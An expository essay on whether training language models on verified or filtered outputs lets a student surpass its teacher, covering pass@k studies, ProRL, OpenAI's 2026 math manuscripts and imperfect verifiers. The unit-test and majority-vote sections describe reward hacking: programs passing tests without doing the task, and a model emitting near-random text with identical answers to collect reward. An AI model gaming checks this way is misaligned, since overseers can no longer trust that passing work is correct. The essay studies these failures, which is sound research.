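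Suppose the task is to pack parcels into as few vans as possible. The model's first program might need 50 vans, and after 1,000 rounds the best one might need 41. The developer now has a better packing program, but the language model has not changed. If the developer clears the stored programs and starts again, the model will be no better at writing packing programs than it was in the first round.

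Li and colleagues list these systems with AlphaGeometry as successes of external signals, and note that some discoveries of this type have proven guarantees better than any that people had found. This is good evidence that a model and an evaluator together can outdo the model alone, and sometimes the experts. It isn't evidence that training on verified output improves a model, because neither of these systems trains one. A developer could add that step by training the next model on the programs the search had found, which would be a form of expert iteration.

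### Later provers

Groups outside Google also trained provers against Lean. The best prover that Hubert and colleagues list from before the 2024 IMO solved 43.4 per cent of miniF2F. In 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview reached 80.7 per cent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9. Both are language models that mix ordinary-language explanations with Lean code. They solved far fewer of the harder Putnam problems than AlphaProof did, even when AlphaProof had only two TPU-minutes per problem. The comparison comes from AlphaProof's own developers, who caution that the provers may have used different versions of miniF2F.

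An unreleased OpenAI model soon beat AlphaProof's olympiad score with a different approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO within the human time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and three former IMO medallists graded them. OpenAI attributed the result to general advances in reinforcement learning and to heavy computation at test time, and said it had not trained the model specifically for the IMO. Checked formal proofs are therefore not the only possible route to this level, although OpenAI did not explain what it used as the check during training.

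### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

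If each family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9 per cent of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem it still can't solve.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about the training. In OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, the company says it began training the model on 28 August and the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. These are in addition to its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published that solution on 8 September, 11 days after training began, so the training run presumably started from a model that was already very capable. OpenAI's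 account doesn't establish whether the model trained on machine-checked proofs, problems with known answers, or another model's verdicts. If the results hold up, the model has proved things that no teacher could have shown it, but we can't attribute those results to verifier-grounded data until OpenAI discloses what the model trained on.

Lean offers the most independent check on the manuscripts, because anyone can rerun it. However, only about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which adds that Lean cannot establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction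 on which the other two depended. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations.

Human review has been slower. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked. Press accounts disagree about the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came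 from one agent answering one prompt, but it hasn't released the prompts or the model. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can reproduce the results.

The Navier–Stokes solution has had closer scrutiny. The model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they prove different intermediate results. The paper claims to bound a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs five, which is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the two use different bounds and derive them differently. The researchers take no position on whether the written proof is correct, only on whether Lean has checked it.

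*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. On 26 October the company announced three more results. It released the model's output for two but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it.

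## What counts as exceeding the teacher

The claim that a student exceeds its teacher can mean at least four things. The student may be right more often when each model has one attempt at a problem. It may solve problems that the teacher fails even with hundreds or thousands of attempts. It may do better on work that no verifier checked during training, such as legal advice after practice in mathematics. Or it may surpass the best existing system, not only the model that produced its training data.

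A student can meet one of these standards and fail another. A small model that learns to solve problems it never solved before may still be far behind the leading models. But a company that owns the leading model can set a new record just by making it reliable on problems it already solves one time in ten.

Most of the evidence comes from RLVR studies, which compare the trained model with the base model, the version before RLVR training.

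### One attempt or many

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.01. Afterwards it solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Its average pass@1 nearly triples, from 0.155 to 0.45. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model is nearly certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 0.96. The trained model's is only 0.5, because more attempts don't help with B. The untrained model is already slightly ahead at eight attempts.

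Researchers have to estimate these probabilities from samples. If they draw n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, their estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct answer, which usually requires a verifier. A pass@256 of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Any claim that a model can't solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed.

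### The case that RLVR only makes a model more reliable

The best-known study of this question is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, the researchers mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They set k as high as 128 on some tests and 1,024 on others, including AIME 2024.

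The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming and image problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

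In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
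| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as accurate on new problems when given one attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer of them when given 256 attempts. It also still failed on the first attempt at many problems it could sometimes solve. With five other reinforcement-learning methods, the trained model's pass@1 was similarly more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

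The researchers think that pre-training makes RLVR possible and also limits it. A model that wrote random tokens would never earn a reward, so it needs pre-training to produce plausible attempts. But those attempts mostly follow patterns from pre-training, and the verifier can only reward what the model writes. RLVR also reduces the variety of the answers. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature to restore that variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

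Researchers tested whether the trained model had found new kinds of reasoning by measuring how probable its solutions were under the base model. The solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. However, the test covered only two problems, and it averaged over all the tokens in a solution, which could hide a single decisive step that the base model would hardly ever take.

A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k. In this comparison, copying a stronger teacher expanded the range of problems the student could solve, but practice against a verifier did not. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple contrast between copied and checked data, though R1's own abilities came partly from RLVR, and DeepSeek had filtered R1's solutions for correct answers.

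*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* limits its conclusion to current methods. On the paper's website, the researchers say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base model, and they accept that larger models and more data could change the result.

### Longer training

Liu and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025. They argued that base models catch up mainly in fields where they were already well trained, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), started from a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1. It penalised the model for drifting from a reference version but regularly updated that reference, so the model could keep changing. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes their gains as continuing over thousands of training steps, compared with a maximum of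 450 in the table above. *BroRL* (2025) cites ProRL as evidence that longer training can expand what a model can solve, and proposes taking more samples per problem as another way to do this.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the ProRL models and their base model up to 16,384 attempts at each question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring the points of a network, ProRL still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, which fits the argument that there is more to gain in less familiar fields.

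But the same model failed 175 questions that its base model could solve. Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions. If two identical models each solve a question once in 2,000 attempts on average, each has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it within 2,048, so one will often succeed where the other fails. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and this model had more than three losses for every gain.

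Many of ProRL's most impressive improvements were in reliability. On one hard version of the colouring puzzle, it solved 96 per cent of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent in one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 per cent and ProRL only 30 per cent.

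### A little help at the edge

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but even a low success rate is enough for learning to start. At a success rate of 5 per cent, about a third of groups of eight attempts include at least one success, and RLVR can raise the rate from there.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method built on this idea. The model first makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows roughly where its limit lies. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that limit, including some that the model never solved, and the model trains on them. Next, the model goes through ordinary RLVR on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that nearly every attempt fails. The researchers repeated the cycle three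 times with each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

The new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over two years of AIME and a set of 500 other competition problems, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 26.7 per cent of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. Plain RLVR left that score unchanged, and the new method raised it to 45.6 per cent. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable.

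These gains would meet the stricter standard of exceeding the base model, but it isn't clear how much the verifier contributed to them. The researchers don't name the teacher, and they compare the full method only with the base model and plain RLVR, so the teacher's solutions may have been essential. The student may have learned general techniques from those solutions, though it didn't simply memorise them, since there were so few and the test problems were different.

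Some of the numbers are also puzzling. The percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. A model distilled from a later version of R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt, although DeepSeek's earlier 32-billion-parameter distilled model had solved most of them. If the test cut off long answers, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

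Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put solved examples in front of some training problems, then gradually withdrew them. They tested this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The starting model solved none of the test problems, and showing it examples without training raised this only to 0.4 per cent. Plain RLVR raised it to 5.0 per cent, mostly by teaching the model to write valid Q, and RLVR with the temporary examples raised it to 26.3 per cent. The researchers didn't give the starting model hundreds of attempts, so this is strong evidence that accuracy rose, but not that the trained model can solve problems the starting model couldn't have solved with more attempts.

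### Better steps, longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, explain how RLVR could expand the range of problems a model can solve, without a teacher. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24 per cent. If practice on single steps raises its accuracy on each to 70 per cent, the probability becomes 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 per cent. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

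The test used four invented systems of symbols, each with its own rules. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, so "ad" is 3 and "ef" is 33. Going forward "ad" steps and then back "ef" steps leaves a traveller 30 steps, or "ec", behind the start. Models with 3 to 12 billion weights were trained only on single operations like this one, then tested on problems that chained two to five of them together.

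After training, the model succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6 per cent of the problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. Its average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent. Success on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, as the explanation predicts. However, the Llama and Gemma models lost some single-step skills that they had previously mastered.

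Part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is about what counts as unsolvable. A model that solves a problem in 0.24 per cent of attempts has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,900 attempts. Wu and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts, so by their standard the base model could already solve such a problem.

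This difference in standards stops mattering for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves a 20-step problem about once in 29 billion attempts, too rarely for repeated sampling to help in practice. If training raises its accuracy per step to 90 per cent, it solves the problem about 12 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only up to five steps, and real problems may need an idea that can't be reached by combining familiar steps. Still, their mechanism is the most convincing reason to think that RLVR can do more than make old solutions reliable.

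### Testing the objections

When k is large, a model can find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. This could favour base models, whose answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

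These checks may have been too lenient. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, but one reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic mistakes cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Cai and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues, who found RLVR more beneficial when the measure took account of the reasoning. However, guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

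Base models might also do well because they saw the test problems during pre-training. This is unlikely for the Reasoning Gym puzzles that Wu and colleagues used, because programs generate them, yet the base model still caught up with or overtook ProRL on several. Memorised answers therefore can't account for the whole pattern. They are also unlikely to explain the opposing evidence from Wang and colleagues, who used invented systems.

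Several results weaken the objection that Yue and colleagues trained for too short a time. Pass@256 fell steadily as their training went on. Even after much longer training, the ProRL model lost more solvable questions than it gained. On two mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues saw pass@k rise partway through training and then end below where it started. More attempts per problem during training may help. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 attempts improved the trained model's pass@k, but the base model still overtook it.

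It is harder to rule out that these results depend on model size. In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion weights, and in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which they describe as close to the leading models of mid-2025. Wu and colleagues found much smaller net losses in models with 14 billion weights than in ProRL, but those models were also trained differently. Cai and Wang's positive results come from models with at most 12 billion weights, so the same doubt applies to them. Nobody has published a comparable test of the strongest models of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning.

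### Beyond the checked domain

There is little evidence on whether RLVR improves a model at tasks that have no verifier. Yue and colleagues found that training on one set of competition problems raised pass@1 on a different set, MATH500, from 34.5 to 76.3 per cent, but both sets consist of mathematics problems with definite answers. Some of the increase may also come from learning to format answers, because the base model had no examples to follow and often produced badly formatted text.

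Wu and colleagues' tests included factual questions, science problems and language tasks. Outside mathematics, the second version of ProRL gained 39 questions and lost 113. These totals combine very different tasks, some close to ordinary RLVR practice, so they don't show how far skill in one field carries over to another. They are still a reason for caution, because a model can lose abilities that its training doesn't reward.

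The hand-marked Hungarian exam from the section on filtered reasoning comes closer, but it was still a mathematics exam. None of the studies here ran a direct test, in which researchers would train a model only on mathematics and programming, then have experts grade legal advice or book summaries from it and the base model without knowing which model wrote which. If the trained model scored higher, the researchers would also have to check that it hadn't merely learned to write longer or more confident answers.

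### What each body of evidence supports

The evidence for higher accuracy with one attempt is strong. STaR, ReST-EM and RLVR all improved it, and Yue and colleagues found the same improvement in the experiments that led them to doubt RLVR's broader benefits. Single-attempt accuracy also matters most to users without a verifier, because they can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

Plain RLVR has mostly done poorly on problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. ProRL shows that a model can learn to solve some of them, but it usually loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Cai and colleagues report a clear net gain, though with a teacher's help. Wang and colleagues show that training on short problems can make longer ones solvable when attempts are limited to 128. The strongest example is AlphaProof, which combined reinforcement learning with search and reached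 a level that its earlier versions could not reach with extra search alone.

Almost no direct evidence supports the claim that these gains extend to unchecked work. The pass@k studies also can't show whether a student can surpass the best existing system, because nearly all of them used small models that were already far behind it. AlphaGo Zero did surpass every earlier Go program, and AlphaProof surpassed every earlier system that writes formal proofs. Go and formal proof both have exact rules, so a system can search for a long time and still check its results reliably.

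In other fields, a developer may be able to take the lead without expanding the range of problems its model can solve. The Qwen model in the table above solved about 10 per cent of new problems in one attempt and 69 per cent in 256. If the world's best model had a similar gap, training that closed even half of it would produce a system more capable in practice than any other, although the earlier version could have solved the same problems with enough attempts. RLVR could therefore advance the state of the art even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right about its limits.

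## Tests, simulators and judging models as imperfect checks

Suppose a check accepts 95 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If a teacher solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and writes 1,000 solutions, the check keeps 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 70 per cent of the kept solutions are right. If the teacher solves the problem only 1 per cent of the time, the check keeps about 10 right solutions and 99 wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the kept solutions are right.

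In general, if the teacher's success rate is p, and the check accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the share of kept answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table shows this share, in per cent, for a check that accepts 95 per cent of right answers.

| Teacher's success rate | Check accepts 10% of wrong answers | Check accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
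| 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 20 | 70 | 96 |
| 5 | 33 | 83 |
| 1 | 9 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The verifier is equally good in every row of a column, but the results get worse because wrong answers increasingly outnumber right ones. Even if the verifier accepts only a small share of the wrong answers, those it accepts can outnumber the right answers it keeps. An error-free verifier would keep only right answers in every row, but a real one keeps the highest proportion of wrong answers on the hardest problems, where a student has the most to gain over its teacher.

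### How good a check has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a check must be for a student to learn the truth from the answers the check keeps. In their model, the student succeeds if the teacher's success rate is above b/(a + b), and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is below. For the check in the first example, the threshold is about 9.5 per cent, the success rate at which half of the kept answers are right.

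The proof assumes that every question has two possible answers, that the student is a linear classifier with unlimited data, and that the check accepts or rejects each example independently of the others. With only two possible answers, all wrong answers to a question are the same. A language model can give many different wrong answers, so the right answer may be the most common one even if it makes up less than half of the kept set.

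Feng and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which small transformers predicted the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). A prediction counted as right if it was within 1 per cent of the true values, and 20 per cent of the teacher's predictions were. A student trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the teacher, which had trained on 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. When the researchers deliberately made the check accept roughly half of the wrong predictions, the student matched its teacher, even though only about a third of the kept predictions were right. This may be because many of the "wrong" predictions only narrowly missed the 1 per cent limit.

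RLVR can tolerate a weaker check than filtering can, because it compares attempts with each other instead of copying everything that passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on J = a − b, where a is the rate at which the check accepts right attempts and b is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the first example, a right attempt earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one earns 0.10, so J is 0.85. When the teacher succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the average reward is about 0.11. Right attempts score well above that average and wrong ones slightly below it, so training still favours right attempts, even though a filter would produce a training set that is 91 per cent wrong.

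Their analysis, which assumes that the model sometimes finds a right answer by itself, predicts that accuracy will rise towards 100 per cent as long as J is positive. The check's mistakes only slow the rise. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues saw the same turning point when they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the check's verdicts.

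*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports a high tolerance for mistakes. When the verdict was wrong for 5 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the best average score on unit tests (small automatic tests of a program) was 0.892. With 30 per cent of each, it was 0.869. But with 50 per cent, when the verdict is no better than a coin toss, it was still 0.781. Most of that score must have come from something other than the verdicts, such as what the model could already do, so the small drop at 30 per cent is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks. The experiment also used only one random seed.

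### Random mistakes and repeated ones

These results depend on the assumption that the check's mistakes are random, meaning that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi state this assumption explicitly when they derive the same role for J. If it were true, a developer could make up for a weak filter by using it repeatedly. Each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 9.5 in the first example. If each student learned its kept set perfectly and then became the next teacher, the success rate would rise from 1 per cent to 9, 48, 90 and then 99 per cent over four rounds.

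Real checks often make the same mistake every time. If the wrong answers that pass all use one faulty method that the check can't detect, they will pass again in the second round, and the success rate will stay at about 9 per cent however many rounds follow. RLVR may do even worse. Rad and colleagues show that training tends to concentrate on whichever successful method was most common at the start. If the faulty method earns the same reward as the sound one and starts out ten times as common, it should take over.

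*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a consistent bias in the check affects a model over many rounds. It uses linear regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to scattered points. In each round, the model generates new points from its current line, the check accepts those close enough to its own line, and the model fits a new line to the accepted points. In the early rounds, this can reduce the random error that comes from having little real data. In the long run, the model's line converges to the check's line, whether or not that line is correct, and a stricter check only makes this happen sooner.

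For example, the true slope might be 2.0, the check's slope 2.1 and the model's first estimate 1.7. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the check's slope, the model reaches 1.995 after six rounds. Further rounds take it past the true value towards 2.1. A model that started at 2.04 would move further from the true slope with every round.

Yi and colleagues also tested an image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits. The check was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator trained on the tenth of its images that the check rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56. But the check had also trained on those 60,000 digits, so the generator was partly learning,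 indirectly, from real digits outside its initial 500. When the check had trained on fewer real digits, the gains were smaller, and with the weakest checks the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

The theory covers only linear models and simplifies the data so that each dimension can be treated separately. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, remove that simplification. They find that a stricter check can increase the final error even if it measures every answer's error exactly, at least when training updates only some of the model's weights. One reason is that fewer examples survive. Another is that when most of the error comes from the starting model, the surviving examples tend to be ones that model already handled well.

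### Unit tests

Tests that people write before the teacher attempts a programming task are about as independent of the teacher as an answer key, but they cover only some of the possible inputs.

A faulty program for identifying leap years might check only whether the year is divisible by 4. It would be wrong about 3 years in every 400, including 1900 and 2100. Ten randomly chosen test years would miss the fault 93 per cent of the time, and 100 would miss it 47 per cent of the time. A test with the year 1900 would always catch it. If the developer leaves out such a test, every copy of the faulty program passes, so the checking error is repeated rather than random.

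A program can also pass the tests without attempting the task. If the tests use only 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, a program that answers "yes" to 2020 and 2024 and "no" to everything else will pass. In rejection sampling, such a program enters the training data only if the teacher happens to write it. In RLVR, one success makes the model more likely to use the same trick in later attempts, so a small gap in the tests matters more as training continues.

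Tests can also reject good programs, for example when a program prints "yes" and the test expects "true". Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less reliable as tasks get harder, because hard tasks tend to have fewer tests and models increasingly write them. At the extreme, passing could become unrelated to correctness. A teacher that hasn't learned the rule about century years would probably leave it out of both its program and its tests. A computer would still run the tests, but the result would depend on what the teacher had learned.

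Checking the result also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and checking whether the answer stayed the same. After RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them. In 18, the final dependence was close to zero. On puzzles where the reasoning contributed little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. If a developer used such solutions to teach another student, the answers would be right, but the reasoning might not show how to find them. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of training on good worked reasoning before RLVR greatly reduced this problem.

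### Simulators

A simulator calculates what would happen if someone tried the teacher's answer. AlphaZero's simulated game was the real game, so the results were always right. A robotics developer has to estimate physical quantities for the simulator, and any error in those estimates affects its verdicts.

Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a mark one metre away. The puck travels v²/(2μg), where v is its release speed, μ is the friction coefficient between puck and table, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the simulator sets μ to 0.20, the robot learns to release the puck at 1.98 metres per second, which hits the mark in simulation. If the real value is 0.25, the same release speed moves the puck only 80 centimetres. The correct speed for the real table is 2.21 metres per second, but in the simulator that would send the puck 25 centimetres too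 far.

If the puck has to stop within 5 centimetres of the mark, the simulator rejects the push that would work and accepts one that always fails. The simulator is misleading even though it is independent of the teacher, and more simulated practice would only make the robot more consistent at the wrong speed. A few pushes on the real table would reveal the error. The developer could also vary the simulated friction between attempts, so that no single speed always works. The robot might then learn a method that depends less on friction, such as guiding the puck all the way to the mark. This helps only if the simulator includes whatever makes the real task difficult. If the real table slopes and the simulated one never does, varying the friction won't prepare the robot for the slope.

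A rough simulator may be more useful for finding answers than for producing training data. Suppose a program predicts which molecules bind to a certain protein, and one candidate in 1,000 does. If the program accepts 95 per cent of those that bind and 1 per cent of the rest, about 9 per cent of the molecules it recommends will bind, as in the table above. A laboratory would then need to test about 11 recommended molecules to find one that binds, instead of 1,000. But a student trained directly on the recommendations would learn from a set that is about 91 per cent wrong. If the laboratory tests the molecules first, the student can train on the results of the experiments.

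### A second model as the judge

For tasks such as summarising a report, developers may have no test to run. Gupta and Joshi describe reward systems in which a language model scores the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a summary of a medical trial, the rubric might give one point for stating the number of patients, one for reporting the main result and one for clear writing. The judge can check the first two against the original report, but its score for clear writing depends on its own standards. If it gives higher scores to long sentences, student models trained on those scores will probably learn to write them, much as the regression model learned the check's slope.

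A stronger model does not always make a better judge. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, then trained another copy of Llama 2 on a selection of them. When the selection consisted of the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 3, the student did about as well as one trained on randomly chosen summaries, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. When Llama 2 selected from its own output in the same way, the student beat the original model. Feng and colleagues think that self-selection favoured examples that were easy for Llama 2 to learn, and that the extra news articles also helped.

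The best results came from selecting the summaries closest to ones written by people. A student trained on the closest 12.5 per cent beat a model trained on all the human summaries. However, the selection and the final test both measured how many words a summary shared with the human version, so the student may have improved at matching words more than at summarising.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got better results from strong judges when they asked them directly whether answers were correct. They had models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families solve mathematics problems and check each other's solutions. A more capable judge raised the accuracy of the kept solutions by more when the model writing them stayed the same. A more capable writer gained less from the same judge, because its mistakes were harder to spot. This is a problem for a company that already has the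 best model, since it can't use a stronger one to judge the answers.

### Majority vote

A developer without an answer key can check answers by majority vote among the model's own attempts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this vote to set the reward in reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights attempted each mathematics problem 32 times, and each attempt that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

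At first, this worked almost as well as using the real answers. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems essentially matched that of ordinary RLVR, and on all three it was about double the starting level. But on the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. If all 32 attempts end in "1", they agree, so they all earn the full reward. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued longer.

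Even before the collapse, the vote can favour a wrong answer on the questions where the model most needs help. Suppose the right answer appears in 40 per cent of attempts and one wrong answer appears in 45 per cent. The vote rejects every right attempt and accepts three quarters of the wrong ones (45 out of 60), so J is −0.75 for that question. Training should then make the right answer rarer. The method can still improve average accuracy if the most common answer is right on enough other questions.

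Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. This keeps most of the benefit but again requires an answer key, now used to decide when to stop rather than which answers to reward.

### A model that judges its own answers

The model can also read its solutions and decide which ones are right. This might seem circular, but checking is often easier than solving, as with the factors of 8,633. Song and colleagues measure the possible benefit with the generation–verification gap:

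gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

For the check at the start of this section, with a teacher that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the gap is about 50 percentage points. The definition applies to any judge, but Song and colleagues mainly studied models judging themselves. If the gap is zero, the filter has not made the answers more accurate, so there is no reason to expect a better student.

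The smallest models tested had almost no gap on mathematics problems, even though they solved some of them. Larger models did better, and with one method of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used for pre-training. On factual questions from Natural Questions, even a model with 72 billion weights gained less than one point, because rereading its own answer did not supply facts it lacked.

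On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-weight Qwen 2 model's accuracy from 9 per cent to 26 per cent. The smaller versions gained nothing, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving a puzzle. The gain from filtering therefore depends on whether the particular model can do the checking, as well as on whether checking is easier in principle.

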